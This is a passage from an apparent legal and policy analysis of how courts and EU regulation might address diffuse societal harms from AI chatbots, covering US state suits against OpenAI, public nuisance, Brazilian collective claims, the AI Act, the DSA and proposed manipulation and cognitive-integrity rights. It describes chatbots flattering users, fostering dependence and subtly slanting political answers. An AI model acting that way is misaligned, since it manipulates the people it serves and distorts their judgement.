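The state's lawyers argue that OpenAI's leaders have called for restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But a company can support regulation and still object to a circuit judge in a rural Florida county imposing it, since the judge has no technical staff and hears only from the parties to one dispute.

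In a statement quoted by News From The States, OpenAI responded that minors need significant protection and that it has industry-leading safeguards in place. The statement addresses the claims about children but not the one about adults' critical thinking. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company has also argued in private suits over a shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT is not a product. If Florida's courts accepted that argument, the two product-liability counts would fail, but it would not defeat the consumer-protection counts, because the state's consumer-protection statute covers services as well as goods.

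### The suits that followed

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compared the eight complaints. The states coordinated their suits, hired the same outside lawyers and used long identical passages, but each filed in its own courts. The complaints differ in minor ways. Montana's adds claims under its privacy law, for example, and Iowa's has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

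The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. Bernard and Hendrix find that most of the examples involve physical harm or things that can lead to it, such as encouraging delusions. The examples also include financial harms, such as bad tax advice, and harm to critical thinking, though the latter is a minor part of the case. Sycophancy has a larger role. The states present it and the models' imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. This argument would turn an alignment-relevant harm into an ordinary commercial wrong, because a court can understand a company's motive for training a model to keep people talking. The argument is less convincing if the model learned to flatter as an unwanted side effect of training on users' ratings.

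OpenAI responded much as it had in Florida. It pointed to its protections for children and promised to keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Texas has also sued the company and Altman under consumer-protection law, over harmful advice and a chatbot the state considers addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). None of these cases has come to trial.

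California took a different approach in November with the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition statutes. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested its most advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, endangering everyone who depends on computers connected to the internet, whether or not they have ever used ChatGPT. California argues that these people should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments.

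California's claim is closer to a traditional nuisance case than anything in Florida's complaint. It resembles a case against someone who stores explosives in a city, because the danger comes from the defendant's own activity and threatens whoever is nearby. It has little to do with lost skills or altered beliefs. But if California wins, other states will be able to cite a ruling that the way a company develops AI can violate a public right, and they may then try the argument on slower harms.

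### What the social media cases decided

Many of the claims against OpenAI follow a pattern that lawyers developed against social media companies. Those lawsuits challenged features such as endless feeds and constant notifications, and what the companies had told parents about safety, rather than particular posts. Their outcomes are the best available evidence on whether this approach works.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had broken the state's consumer-protection law by misleading people about children's safety, and set the penalty at $375 million. A day later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had damaged her mental health. It awarded $6 million in damages. In August Meta and the states agreed to a settlement that Bernard and Hendrix call a landmark.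 Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts it at $18 billion.

The New Mexico verdict supports the practical half of the second view. The state won a large sum by counting violations, without having to prove what had happened to each child. No individual claimant could have done that, and the Los Angeles award was much smaller. States have also shown that they can keep a case going for years against one of the richest companies in the world.

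The verdicts did much less to expand the list of protected interests. New Mexico's jury punished misleading statements and unconscionable practices, which the statute already prohibited. The state's separate nuisance claim was for the judge to decide. The first view already covers the Los Angeles case, because the woman suffered harm to her mental health. A settlement is a contract, so it sets no precedent that later judges must follow. People also accuse social media of shortening attention spans and coarsening public debate, but neither jury had to decide whether those are harms in law.

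Chatbot cases may be easier to win than social media cases in one respect. A federal statute generally protects online companies from liability for what other people post, so plaintiffs in the social media suits had to frame their claims to avoid it. A chatbot composes its own replies, which probably makes that protection harder for its developer to claim.

### Whether public nuisance has any limits

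Many lawyers think public nuisance is too vague for this use. If any annoyance to the community is enough, an attorney general can sue over almost anything people dislike, and a company cannot know in advance what it must avoid.

The Oklahoma Supreme Court took this side in 2021. A trial judge had ordered the drug company Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards dealing with the state's opioid crisis, on the grounds that its misleading marketing of painkillers was a public nuisance. The Supreme Court reversed the order by five votes to one, for three main reasons:

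- Selling a product rarely violates a public right. People who become addicted to a drug suffer individual injuries, however many of them there are.
- The company no longer controlled the pills once it had sold them, so it could not end the nuisance.
- A manufacturer could remain liable for ever for products it had sold decades before.

The judges asked where such claims would end, and whether sugar producers would become liable for obesity or carmakers for air pollution. The year before, the American Law Institute had similarly advised against using public nuisance for harm caused by products. Florida also has a precedent against such claims. In 2001 one of its appeal courts rejected a county's suit against gun manufacturers, describing it as an attempt to regulate firearms through the judiciary.

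Supporters of nuisance suits can reply that other courts have drawn workable limits. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld an order making three companies help pay to remove lead paint from old houses. It held them liable because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous to children, not merely because they had sold it. A chatbot developer that honestly warned people about its product would have a good defence under that rule. The decision should also help California in its case against OpenAI, although that case does not depend on the sale of a product.

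The Oklahoma court's point about control is much weaker for a chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers. Johnson & Johnson could not control its drugs after they were sold, but the developer can change how the model behaves for every user at once, or switch it off. It can also retire an old model, so its liability would not have to last for ever. Neither argument works for models that anyone can download, because their developers give up control in much the same way as a drug company does.

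The point about public rights is harder to answer. A million people with weaker judgement closely resemble the patients in the Oklahoma case, and Florida's description of the problem as one of public health does not change that. A state would do better to argue that AI had damaged something its people share, such as the reliability of court records or local news. Such harms fit the idea of a public right best, but they are among the hardest to bring to court. The state would have to persuade a judge that a right to reliable information exists and can be enforced. Judges in the United States would also be wary of an order that required the state to decide which statements damage public knowledge, because the constitution protects a great deal of false speech.

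### Diffuse interests in Brazil

Brazilian law expressly allows claims over diffuse interests. Article 81 of the Consumer Defence Code, enacted in 1990, defines these as interests that go beyond the individual, cannot be divided, and belong to indeterminate people linked by factual circumstances. A misleading television advertisement is a standard example. Everyone who might see it has an interest in stopping it, but nobody can identify them all, and a court cannot stop the advertisement for one viewer while letting it run for another.

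The article distinguishes this from two other situations. The customers of a bank that uses an unlawful contract term form a definite group, and they all have a legal relationship with the bank. The buyers of a car with faulty brakes each have a separate claim, and the law merely lets somebody bring their claims together. American class actions mostly resemble the car case.

Brazil's statute on public civil actions lets public prosecutors, the federal government, states, municipalities, and associations that have existed for at least a year sue over a diffuse interest. An association can therefore sue when the authorities choose not to. That option would have been useful in the United States after the FTC dropped its order against Rytr. The statute covers the environment, consumers and several other named matters, as well as any other diffuse or collective interest.

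In principle, this suits the town with the maternity ward very well, because its residents' interest in reliable news about the hospital is indivisible and all they have in common is that they live there. But article 81 only defines the kind of interest at stake. A prosecutor would still have to show that somebody had acted unlawfully, which is difficult when the errors come from a dozen websites that copied one another.

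Brazilian courts can also award collective moral damages, which are payments for serious non-financial injury to a community's values. In 2017 the Superior Court of Justice upheld an award against a broadcaster whose programme had ridiculed children in paternity disputes. The judges did not require proof that any viewer or child had suffered distress, because the insult to the children's dignity was enough. The money normally goes into a public fund for repairing damage to diffuse interests, so the letting agent would not have to prove anything but would receive none of it.

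At least one case of this kind has involved AI. In 2018 ViaQuatro, the operator of a São Paulo metro line, installed advertising screens with cameras that estimated passengers' age, gender and emotional reactions. The consumer association Idec sued on behalf of everyone who used the line. A court awarded R$100,000 in collective moral damages in 2021, and an appeal court raised this to R$500,000 (about $100,000) in 2023. No passenger had to show that the cameras had filmed or harmed them.

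The case shows that courts can deal with an AI system that affects a crowd of unidentified people. But it concerned privacy and the use of people's images, which Brazilian law already protected, and no Brazilian court appears to have made a similar award for what a chatbot did to people's beliefs or skills. The amount is also hard to explain, because judges have little to base a figure on when nobody has to prove a loss. Two courts that considered the same cameras arrived at amounts that differed by a factor of five.

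## Third view: EU risk regulation already reaches harms to society

An authority that sues on the public's behalf, as in Florida or São Paulo, must persuade a judge that a company has already done something wrong. European Union law also has duties that apply before any wrongdoing. It requires the largest online services to identify and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections and public debate. If a company fails to do this, the European Commission can fine it without identifying anyone who was injured.

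The Commission has used these powers against TikTok Lite, a version of the video app that rewarded people with points for watching videos and inviting friends. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over the rewards rather than the videos, objecting that TikTok had launched a potentially addictive feature without first assessing the risks, particularly to children. By August TikTok had withdrawn the rewards from the EU and given a binding commitment not to bring them back. Supporters of the third view want the Commission to treat chatbots the same way, and they think it already has most of the laws it needs.

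### A slightly slanted assistant

Those laws are hardest to apply to a harm that involves no addiction, fraud or illegal content. Suppose ten million people in the EU ask the same AI assistant about pensions. Its figures are accurate and it gives arguments on both sides, but it usually puts the case for a higher retirement age first and words it a little more confidently. The developer did not intend this slant, which arose because the people who rated answers during training happened to prefer ones written this way. If the slant is a harm, it is therefore one relevant to AI alignment.

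No single answer would strike a fair-minded reader as propaganda. But if the answers change the vote of one user in a hundred, one product has moved 100,000 votes in the same direction. (The proportion is invented, though experiments have found that conversations with chatbots can change political opinions.)

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act of 2024 prohibits a short list of practices, and article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. This ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A practice has to meet three conditions:

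- The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
- This materially distorts the behaviour of a person or group. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The distortion causes significant harm to a person or group, or is reasonably likely to.

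The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, interpret parts of this generously. Under the guidelines, a system can be manipulative even if nobody designed it to be, for example if it learned in training that manipulation earned good ratings. Cumulative effects also count in judging whether harm is significant, and the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. This could help the man who stopped speaking to his sister, since months of small nudges might add up to serious psychological harm.

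It helps much less with the slanted assistant. Anyone can see the order in which the assistant presents its arguments, and a reader who has both sides and the right figures can still make an informed decision. A lawyer might argue that the assistant has distorted the behaviour of voters as a group, but would still have to show that it appreciably impaired their ability to decide. Harm is just as hard to establish, because the guidelines mainly cover physical, psychological and financial harm. Somebody who comes to favour a later retirement age has suffered none of these, and their new view may be correct. Counting cumulative effects increases the harm, but it doesn't make a mild slant a manipulative technique.

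Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. It might cover an assistant that pressed its views on lonely pensioners, but this one gives everybody much the same answer. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to amend article 5, but only to add a ban on AI that produces sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

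The Act also permits certain high-risk uses, subject to strict requirements. One of them is influencing elections or how people vote. But this category covers only systems *intended* for that purpose, and this assistant is intended to answer questions.

Other high-risk uses have more to do with aggregate disempowerment. A bank that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness will need a human to oversee the system, although the same legislators agreed to postpone most of these requirements until December 2027. But these requirements apply to one system at a time so, like article 22 of the GDPR, they don't require anyone to consider how many of the town's decisions depend on rankings.

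### Systemic risk from general-purpose models

The AI Act comes much closer to Smuha's idea of societal harm in its rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and are used in the main chatbots. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable of these models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

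A developer whose model is powerful enough must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The slanted assistant fits the part of the definition about society quite well. Its developer might reply that the risk is not "specific" to highly capable models, because a much weaker one could have the same slant. The Commission could answer that ten million people would not ask a weaker model about pensions. Incident reporting is less useful here, because a serious incident is something like a death, a breakdown of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental-rights law, and a slant that lasts for two years has no obvious moment to report.

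The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It places particular emphasis on long conversations and on influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

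This describes gradual manipulation better than anything in tort law. But "strategic" is a poor description of a bias that came from the taste of a few hundred raters. The Code focuses mainly on models that are very good at persuading, particularly when someone uses them with an aim, and a model can be slanted without being especially persuasive. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the main four, and the Code gives risks to democratic processes as an example. A conscientious developer could therefore test for the slant under this heading. It would then apply its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could find the slant and still decide that it was too small to matter, subject to review by the Commission.

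### The Digital Services Act

The EU's best answer to the slanted assistant is the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, which has special rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks from their design, operation and use at least once a year. It lists four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
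- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of information, media pluralism and consumer protection
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Only the first group requires anything illegal to have happened. Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, such as changing an algorithm. Independent auditors check the company's compliance every year, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

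On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission designated no other chatbot that day. Some AI products, such as Google's AI Overviews (the machine-written summaries in its search results), were already subject to the same rules because they belong to larger services.

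It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users there, and that it can answer many questions without searching the web. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service". The Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not private messaging. But article 34 also covers systems "related" to the designated service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function as one. They add that the design of the underlying model affects the information people receive, so the assessment may have to consider the model even if the chat function is not a related system.

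This could decide the case of the slanted assistant. If its developer has the same kind of designation, the way the assistant selects and ranks sources when it searches the web for pension news is clearly part of the search service. But the developer could argue that an answer based on what the assistant learned in training falls outside the designation. A user would see little difference between the two answers, and both could lean the same way.

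If the Commission does treat the chat function as covered, the developer has to assess whether the chat function's answers harm civic discourse. People who want a higher retirement age are unlikely to agree that persuading others to support it is a negative effect. A regulator can avoid that dispute by treating the harm as a loss of independence among voters, because millions of people received the same small push from one source. This would be just as worrying if the push went in the other direction. Without taking a position on pensions, the Commission could require the developer to ask the model the same political questions in many different ways and correct any consistent lean. It would still need some idea of what a balanced answer looks like, and on many subjects people disagree about that too.

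Designation also eases Smuha's knowledge gap problem by helping outsiders find a slant that no single user could see. Under article 40, approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites. Researchers could find a chatbot's slant by questioning it, but they would need the company's data to learn how many people had received slanted answers.

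The Commission has little experience of enforcing the DSA against harms this subtle. Its first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers. A month later it opened an investigation into X's chatbot Grok, mainly over sexualised images, some of them potentially illegal. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), who study platform regulation, argue that the DSA's scope and enforcement are insufficient to prevent risks from harmful design.

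### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

An assistant with ten million users is too small for the DSA's special rules unless many more people use it for other things. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 has no user threshold and covers every business that targets consumers in the EU. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the directive as a general safety net. The directive's usual test, which resembles Florida's, is how the average consumer would likely respond.

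However, the response has to be an economic one, such as buying something or keeping a subscription. A consumer authority would have a fairly easy case if the assistant slightly favoured its developer's own pension plan. But the assistant favours a public policy on pensions, so the authority has almost no case unless the developer has advertised the assistant as politically neutral.

In November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly in every member state. The Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. If the act is adopted, companies would have twelve months to prepare after it enters into force. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission chose this form mainly because it wants to enforce some of the rules itself, with fines of up to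 6% of worldwide turnover.

The proposal would also settle an old question by confirming that continuing to use a service, even a free one, counts as a "transactional decision". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this clause in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A company that used unfair methods to keep people talking to a chatbot could therefore break the law without selling them anything. The clause does not help with the slanted assistant, because people use the assistant for its convenience and would probably use it just as much without the slant.

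Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or "otherwise materially distort" their economic behaviour. The DSA has a similar ban, but only for online platforms, so it would not cover a chatbot that the Commission has designated as a search engine. The new article would apply to any trader with an online interface, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. But it may not go beyond economic behaviour. The word "otherwise" suggests that the drafters saw deception and manipulation as ways of distorting economic behaviour too, and a court could easily conclude that political opinions fall outside the ban.

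The letting agent would gain more. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the Commission's recent KIDS Act proposal are the first to put "addictive design" into the operative provisions of EU legislation. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act recognises that certain AI interactions, like endless scrolling, can encourage compulsive or excessive use. But it mostly requires companies to provide an off switch, which Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticises in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects companies to repeat what they did with cookie banners and make the controls so tiresome that people blame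 the law.

An off switch is a particularly weak remedy for someone like the letting agent, because she would have to decide on her own that she relies on the chatbot too much, and she now finds it difficult to decide things on her own.

The proposal also has rules for AI agents that make purchases. According to Dolejš's report in the Czech trade press, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, consumers would have to choose before first using an agent whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds or none. This gives each person a meaningful choice, but if many people let their agents buy without approval, markets could still end up with agents mostly dealing with other agents.

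### Sweden's reply

Sweden's National Board of Trade, a government agency known in Swedish as Kommerskollegium, thinks that EU law has a blind spot. Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by its trade policy adviser Heidi Lund, appeared in April and examines how the main EU instruments deal with lawful AI products whose effects build up across a population. It sorts these effects into three kinds of risk:

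- Informational risks concern the information people have available, such as large amounts of misleading or biased material.
- Cognitive risks are long-term changes in how people interpret information. An example is different groups no longer agreeing on which sources deserve trust.
- Behavioural risks concern what people do, and include dependence on a product and the erosion of independent decision-making.

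The first two correspond roughly to epistemic degradation, and gradual manipulation overlaps with the second and third. Lost skills get little separate attention, although Lund mentions "passivising" design, which makes users less active.

Lund's central argument is that EU law looks for an identifiable breach or injury, while these risks resemble Feinberg's accumulative harm and come from many acts that are each permissible. Taking the instruments in turn, Kommerskollegium gives a different reason why each of them misses such effects:

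| Instrument | Why lawful cumulative effects escape it |
|---|---|
| AI Act | The bans cover clearly identifiable manipulation, and the high-risk rules cover defined uses. Many general-purpose systems influence people without falling under either. |
| Digital Services Act | It recognises systemic risks but sets no enforceable threshold at which a gradual decline in public debate, with nothing illegal involved, requires action. |
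| Product safety law | It can cover mental health, but in practice only where the risk is concrete, immediate and attributable to the product. |
| Consumer law | It protects individual purchasing decisions, not society from a shift in many people's behaviour. |

Labelling does not solve the problem either. The AI Act requires companies to disclose some AI-generated content, but labelled content can still spread and influence people. Users of the slanted assistant already know they are talking to a machine.

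Part of the difficulty is that different authorities supervise products and platforms, while societal risks have "no single regulatory owner", as Kommerskollegium puts it, and no authority has a clear mandate to protect people's cognitive autonomy. A Swedish official who noticed the slanted assistant would have no obvious authority to report it to.

Some of this criticism goes too far. Kommerskollegium describes the DSA as mainly concerned with illegal content, but three of the four groups of risks in article 34 do not depend on illegality, and the TikTok Lite case was about lawful design. Lund concedes in a footnote that the DSA recognises risks to civic discourse and that the weakness lies in enforcement. In another footnote, Lund claims that the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models do not address behavioural influence on users, which is hard to reconcile with the Code of Practice's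 section on harmful manipulation. The analysis also appeared before the Commission designated ChatGPT, which brought at least part of the most widely used chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules.

The objection about thresholds is much stronger. A water company knows how much lead is too much, and an inspector can measure it. Article 34 sets no such threshold for harm to civic discourse, so neither the developer of the slanted assistant nor the Commission can say whether shifting one vote in a hundred is too much. A developer that tests for the slant and decides to tolerate it has a reasonable chance of defending that decision, because the Commission would have to prove that the developer's measures were inadequate.

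Kommerskollegium also distinguishes chatbots from the recommendation systems that most of these laws were written for. A recommendation system pursues a stated goal, such as watch time, which auditors can inspect and regulators can restrict. A language model can become sycophantic without anyone having made that its goal, which is harder to detect and regulate. Lund also argues that language models give everyone broadly similar answers. The danger that people end up in separate bubbles is then smaller than the danger that one product presents contested or uncertain matters to everyone as settled. This fits the slanted assistant well, although many chatbots now remember their users and adapt to them, so they may create bubbles as well.

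Lund wants the Commission to treat behavioural influence as a core systemic risk under the DSA, apply the bans on manipulation consistently and obtain better access to companies' data. She proposes no new legislation. She compares the present situation with early chemicals regulation, when laws dealt with one substance at a time. The EU later adopted a broader system that considers widespread and repeated exposure to many chemicals. Medicines and financial products also go through risk assessment in advance, and this has not stopped innovation in either industry.

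On these points the disagreement with the third view is fairly small. Both sides want to use existing law, and they differ mainly on whether it already protects society or only could. But Kommerskollegium also insists that any new measure should rest on an impact assessment showing that its effects can be monitored, measured and verified. That rule is sensible, but a measure against the slanted assistant would have trouble meeting it. A researcher can measure the slant in an afternoon by asking the assistant the same question a thousand times, but would find it far harder to show how many of the 100,000 voters would have voted differently without it.

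## Fourth view: the law should recognise new interests

Kommerskollegium wants regulators to make fuller use of existing laws. Supporters of the fourth view doubt that this will be enough, because those laws don't protect sound judgement or reliable shared knowledge for its own sake. They want legislators or courts to recognise these as legal interests.

Some proposals would give each person a new right, so that the letting agent could complain about a chatbot's effect on her mind. Others would recognise an interest that belongs to society, so that somebody could act on behalf of the town with the maternity ward without first finding a victim there.

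### Mental integrity and freedom of thought

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already has suitable wording for a personal right. Article 3 guarantees respect for everyone's "physical and mental integrity", and article 10 guarantees freedom of thought. Slow influence by a chatbot is very different from a doctor drugging a patient without consent, which would violate the first, or a government forcing people to renounce their beliefs, which would violate the second.

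In *Why we turn to AI systems*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues for a broader reading of both articles. It takes article 3 to put strong limits on practices that deliberately degrade people's mental functions for profit. It considers article 10 underused, since freedom of thought also protects against illegitimate changes to a person's opinions.

CFG's own term for what needs protecting is *cognitive integrity*. A person has it if she can pay attention, make decisions, think critically and manage her emotions in line with her own goals. Outside influence is compatible with this if she could in principle notice it, weigh it against her goals and contest it, and if it does not exploit superior knowledge of her weaknesses to bypass her deliberation.

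The letting agent's case fits this standard better than it fits any existing tort. She would not need a diagnosis, because CFG thinks a rule that requires illness comes months or years too late. She also would not have to prove that the chatbot alone made her indecisive. CFG would ask whether a particular feature, such as a tendency to agree, demonstrably contributes to a known kind of harm. The developer would probably reply that anyone can notice flattery and ask for a blunter opinion, but she could answer that the ability to notice it is part of what she has lost.

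But the Charter binds EU institutions and member states, and CFG accepts that the articles it relies on do not bind companies directly. Legislators would have to turn them into rules for developers. CFG also says the articles have not been tested on cumulative influence.

The standard is also very broad. It covers abilities that technology has "replaced", which, taken literally, would include the sense of direction of anyone who drives with a satnav. CFG says that it is concerned with systems that displace people's agency, and that AI can also support that agency. A court would still have to decide which of the chatbot's answers had helped the letting agent to think and which had replaced her own thinking.

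### Neurorights and cognitive liberty

Chile has gone furthest in putting such a right into its constitution. A 2021 amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires legislators to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Campaigners call protections like these neurorights.

The Chilean Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted it, had bought a headset that recorded his brain's electrical activity from the American company Emotiv. He objected to how the company stored the recordings. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device.

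The violation in that case was the handling of data from Girardi's brain. A chatbot receives only what the letting agent types, so the part of the amendment about brain activity does not help her. A Chilean lawyer could invoke the amendment's more general words on mental integrity, but no court appears to have applied them to a conversation.

In *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), the American legal scholar Nita Farahany proposes a wider right to cognitive liberty, which she defines as self-determination over one's own brain and mental experiences. An employer who secretly monitored workers' brainwaves for signs of boredom would clearly violate it. The letting agent's case is harder, because self-determination also protects her decision to consult a chatbot thirty times a day. Cognitive liberty might entitle her to know that the developer had trained the chatbot to please her, but a law that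 kept her from using it for her own good would infringe the same right.

Jan Christoph Bublitz, a German legal scholar who has written extensively on freedom of thought, argued in 2022 that campaigners should stop lobbying for neurorights. One of his objections was inflation, the worry that each new right makes the others count for less. A new right can also weaken an older one by narrowing what it covers. If a country adds a special protection for brain data, a company can argue that the older right to "mental integrity" never covered that data.

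CFG avoids much of this objection by not asking for a new right in the Charter. It wants authorities to use cognitive integrity as a shared standard when they enforce the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and consumer law. It also wants the Digital Fairness Act to treat all users as vulnerable to some degree, not only special groups such as children. That would help the letting agent, who belongs to no such group.

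### A right not to be manipulated

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, focuses on what the manipulator does. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes manipulation as influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. It often involves trickery but need not involve a lie. Under this definition, the assistant that took a man's side against his sister every evening arguably manipulated him, even though each reply was honest.

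Sunstein thinks people have a moral right against manipulation (*The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, 2025). *Manipulation as Theft* (2022) bases this right on two grounds, that manipulation insults people's dignity and that it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who know less about their lives. The second ground is weaker against a chatbot whose user has told it about their life every evening for two years.

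Sunstein wants a much smaller legal right. He would start by prohibiting the worst practices, those that take people's money or time, such as hidden contract terms and automatic enrolment in a paid programme. In Conversations with Tyler's *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that this was already fraud. Sunstein replied that it was "almost like fraud". If the term is in the contract but hard to find, the seller may not have lied.

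Sunstein keeps the right against manipulation narrow because he sees a serious risk that a general one would be vague and cover too much. The psychologist Shafir (2015), responding to earlier work by Sunstein, called manipulation an inherent and unavoidable part of the human condition. If that is correct, many parents and shop assistants would violate a general right. Sunstein replies that privacy was also a new and unclear idea around 1900 and gradually acquired definite content. He expects the same to happen with the right against manipulation.

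The letting agent would get little from the first stage. She knows what her subscription costs. If the developer had tuned the chatbot to prolong her evening conversations, she could perhaps say that it had taken her time, but nobody has taken her judgement the way a thief takes a wallet. Sunstein's proposal also leaves out the kind of manipulation that he told Cowen most endangers America, which is political information that makes it hard for people to see what the world is like. But he would not go far beyond the existing limits on what people may post online.

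### Epistemic rights

The British philosopher Lani Watson, in *The Right to Know* (2021), argues that people have epistemic rights, which are rights to goods such as information, knowledge, understanding and truth. A doctor who conceals a diagnosis violates the patient's epistemic rights. Watson has also argued that British newspapers violated their readers' epistemic rights in their coverage of Brexit.

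A right of this kind depends on somebody having a duty to inform. The woman who asked about the maternity ward has a good claim against the hospital, which knew the answer and could have posted its notice sooner. Her claim against the developer of the AI assistant is weaker, at least until a law makes developers answerable for accuracy. The letting agent has no claim to information if everything the chatbot told her was true. She might say that the chatbot's constant agreement deprived her of understanding, but a right to be helped to understand things would impose a much greater duty on a company than a right not to be misled.

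All these personal rights depend on finding someone who has been affected. Teo (2025), in *The Unbearable Likeness of Being*, sees this as a general weakness of human rights law, which focuses on observable harms and so can miss changes in the conditions that allow people to know things and act on them. An interest belonging to society would not have this weakness.

### Smuha's model from environmental law

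People once had to fight pollution mainly through claims about their own land and health. The law now recognises that everyone has an interest in a clean environment, including people who have not noticed it getting dirtier. Smuha thinks the law could treat the societal harms of AI the same way, and borrows three mechanisms from environmental law.

Her first is public oversight, and in particular the environmental impact assessment. Before an authority in the EU approves a motorway, somebody must study its likely effects and the public must be able to comment. Suppose the council in the earlier example wants a model to rank planning objections. Under Smuha's proposal, the council would first have to assess how the model might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, publish the assessment and invite comments. Residents could object to the model even if they had never filed a planning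 objection. Once the system was running, independent auditors would check it and the public would see at least their conclusions.

The second mechanism is public monitoring. The European Environment Agency gathers independent information about the state of the environment, and Smuha wants a new or existing agency to do the same for AI's effects on society. Such an agency could count how many of the town's decisions about housing, credit and planning now depend on rankings. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR requires anyone to do this.

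The third consists of procedural rights that anybody can use without having suffered harm. The model is the Aarhus Convention, an international agreement of 1998. Under the convention, anyone may ask public authorities for environmental information without giving a reason, and may comment on decisions that affect the environment. People may also go to court if an authority ignores these rights or breaks environmental law. Smuha would create equivalent rights for AI in public services, including systems that authorities buy from private companies. She would also explore extending them to private services that shape public life, such as social media. Without that extension, the residents could use these rights to hold the council accountable for its model, but not the local bank.

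Smuha was writing about the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which provided for public oversight but neither of the other mechanisms. The final Act is somewhat closer to her model. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach. Public bodies that use certain high-risk systems, and banks that use AI to score borrowers, will have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them. But the Act does not require them to invite public comments, and it gives nobody a right to go to court on society's behalf.

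That last right has had a difficult history in environmental law too. In 2017 the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention found that the EU was not fully complying with it.

Legislators would also have to define "societal interest", since EU law has no general definition. Smuha suggests starting from article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists values such as freedom, democracy, equality and the rule of law. A town whose residents have lost their influence over planning could cite democracy. The list covers shared knowledge only indirectly, as something democracy needs, and does not clearly cover human skill.

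### A duty to tell the truth

A more specific proposal would deal with shared knowledge directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, want the law to make developers reduce *careless speech*. They use the term for an answer to a factual question that appears authoritative but contains errors, relies on one school of thought, omits vital context, gives no sign of uncertainty, or has missing or inaccurate references.

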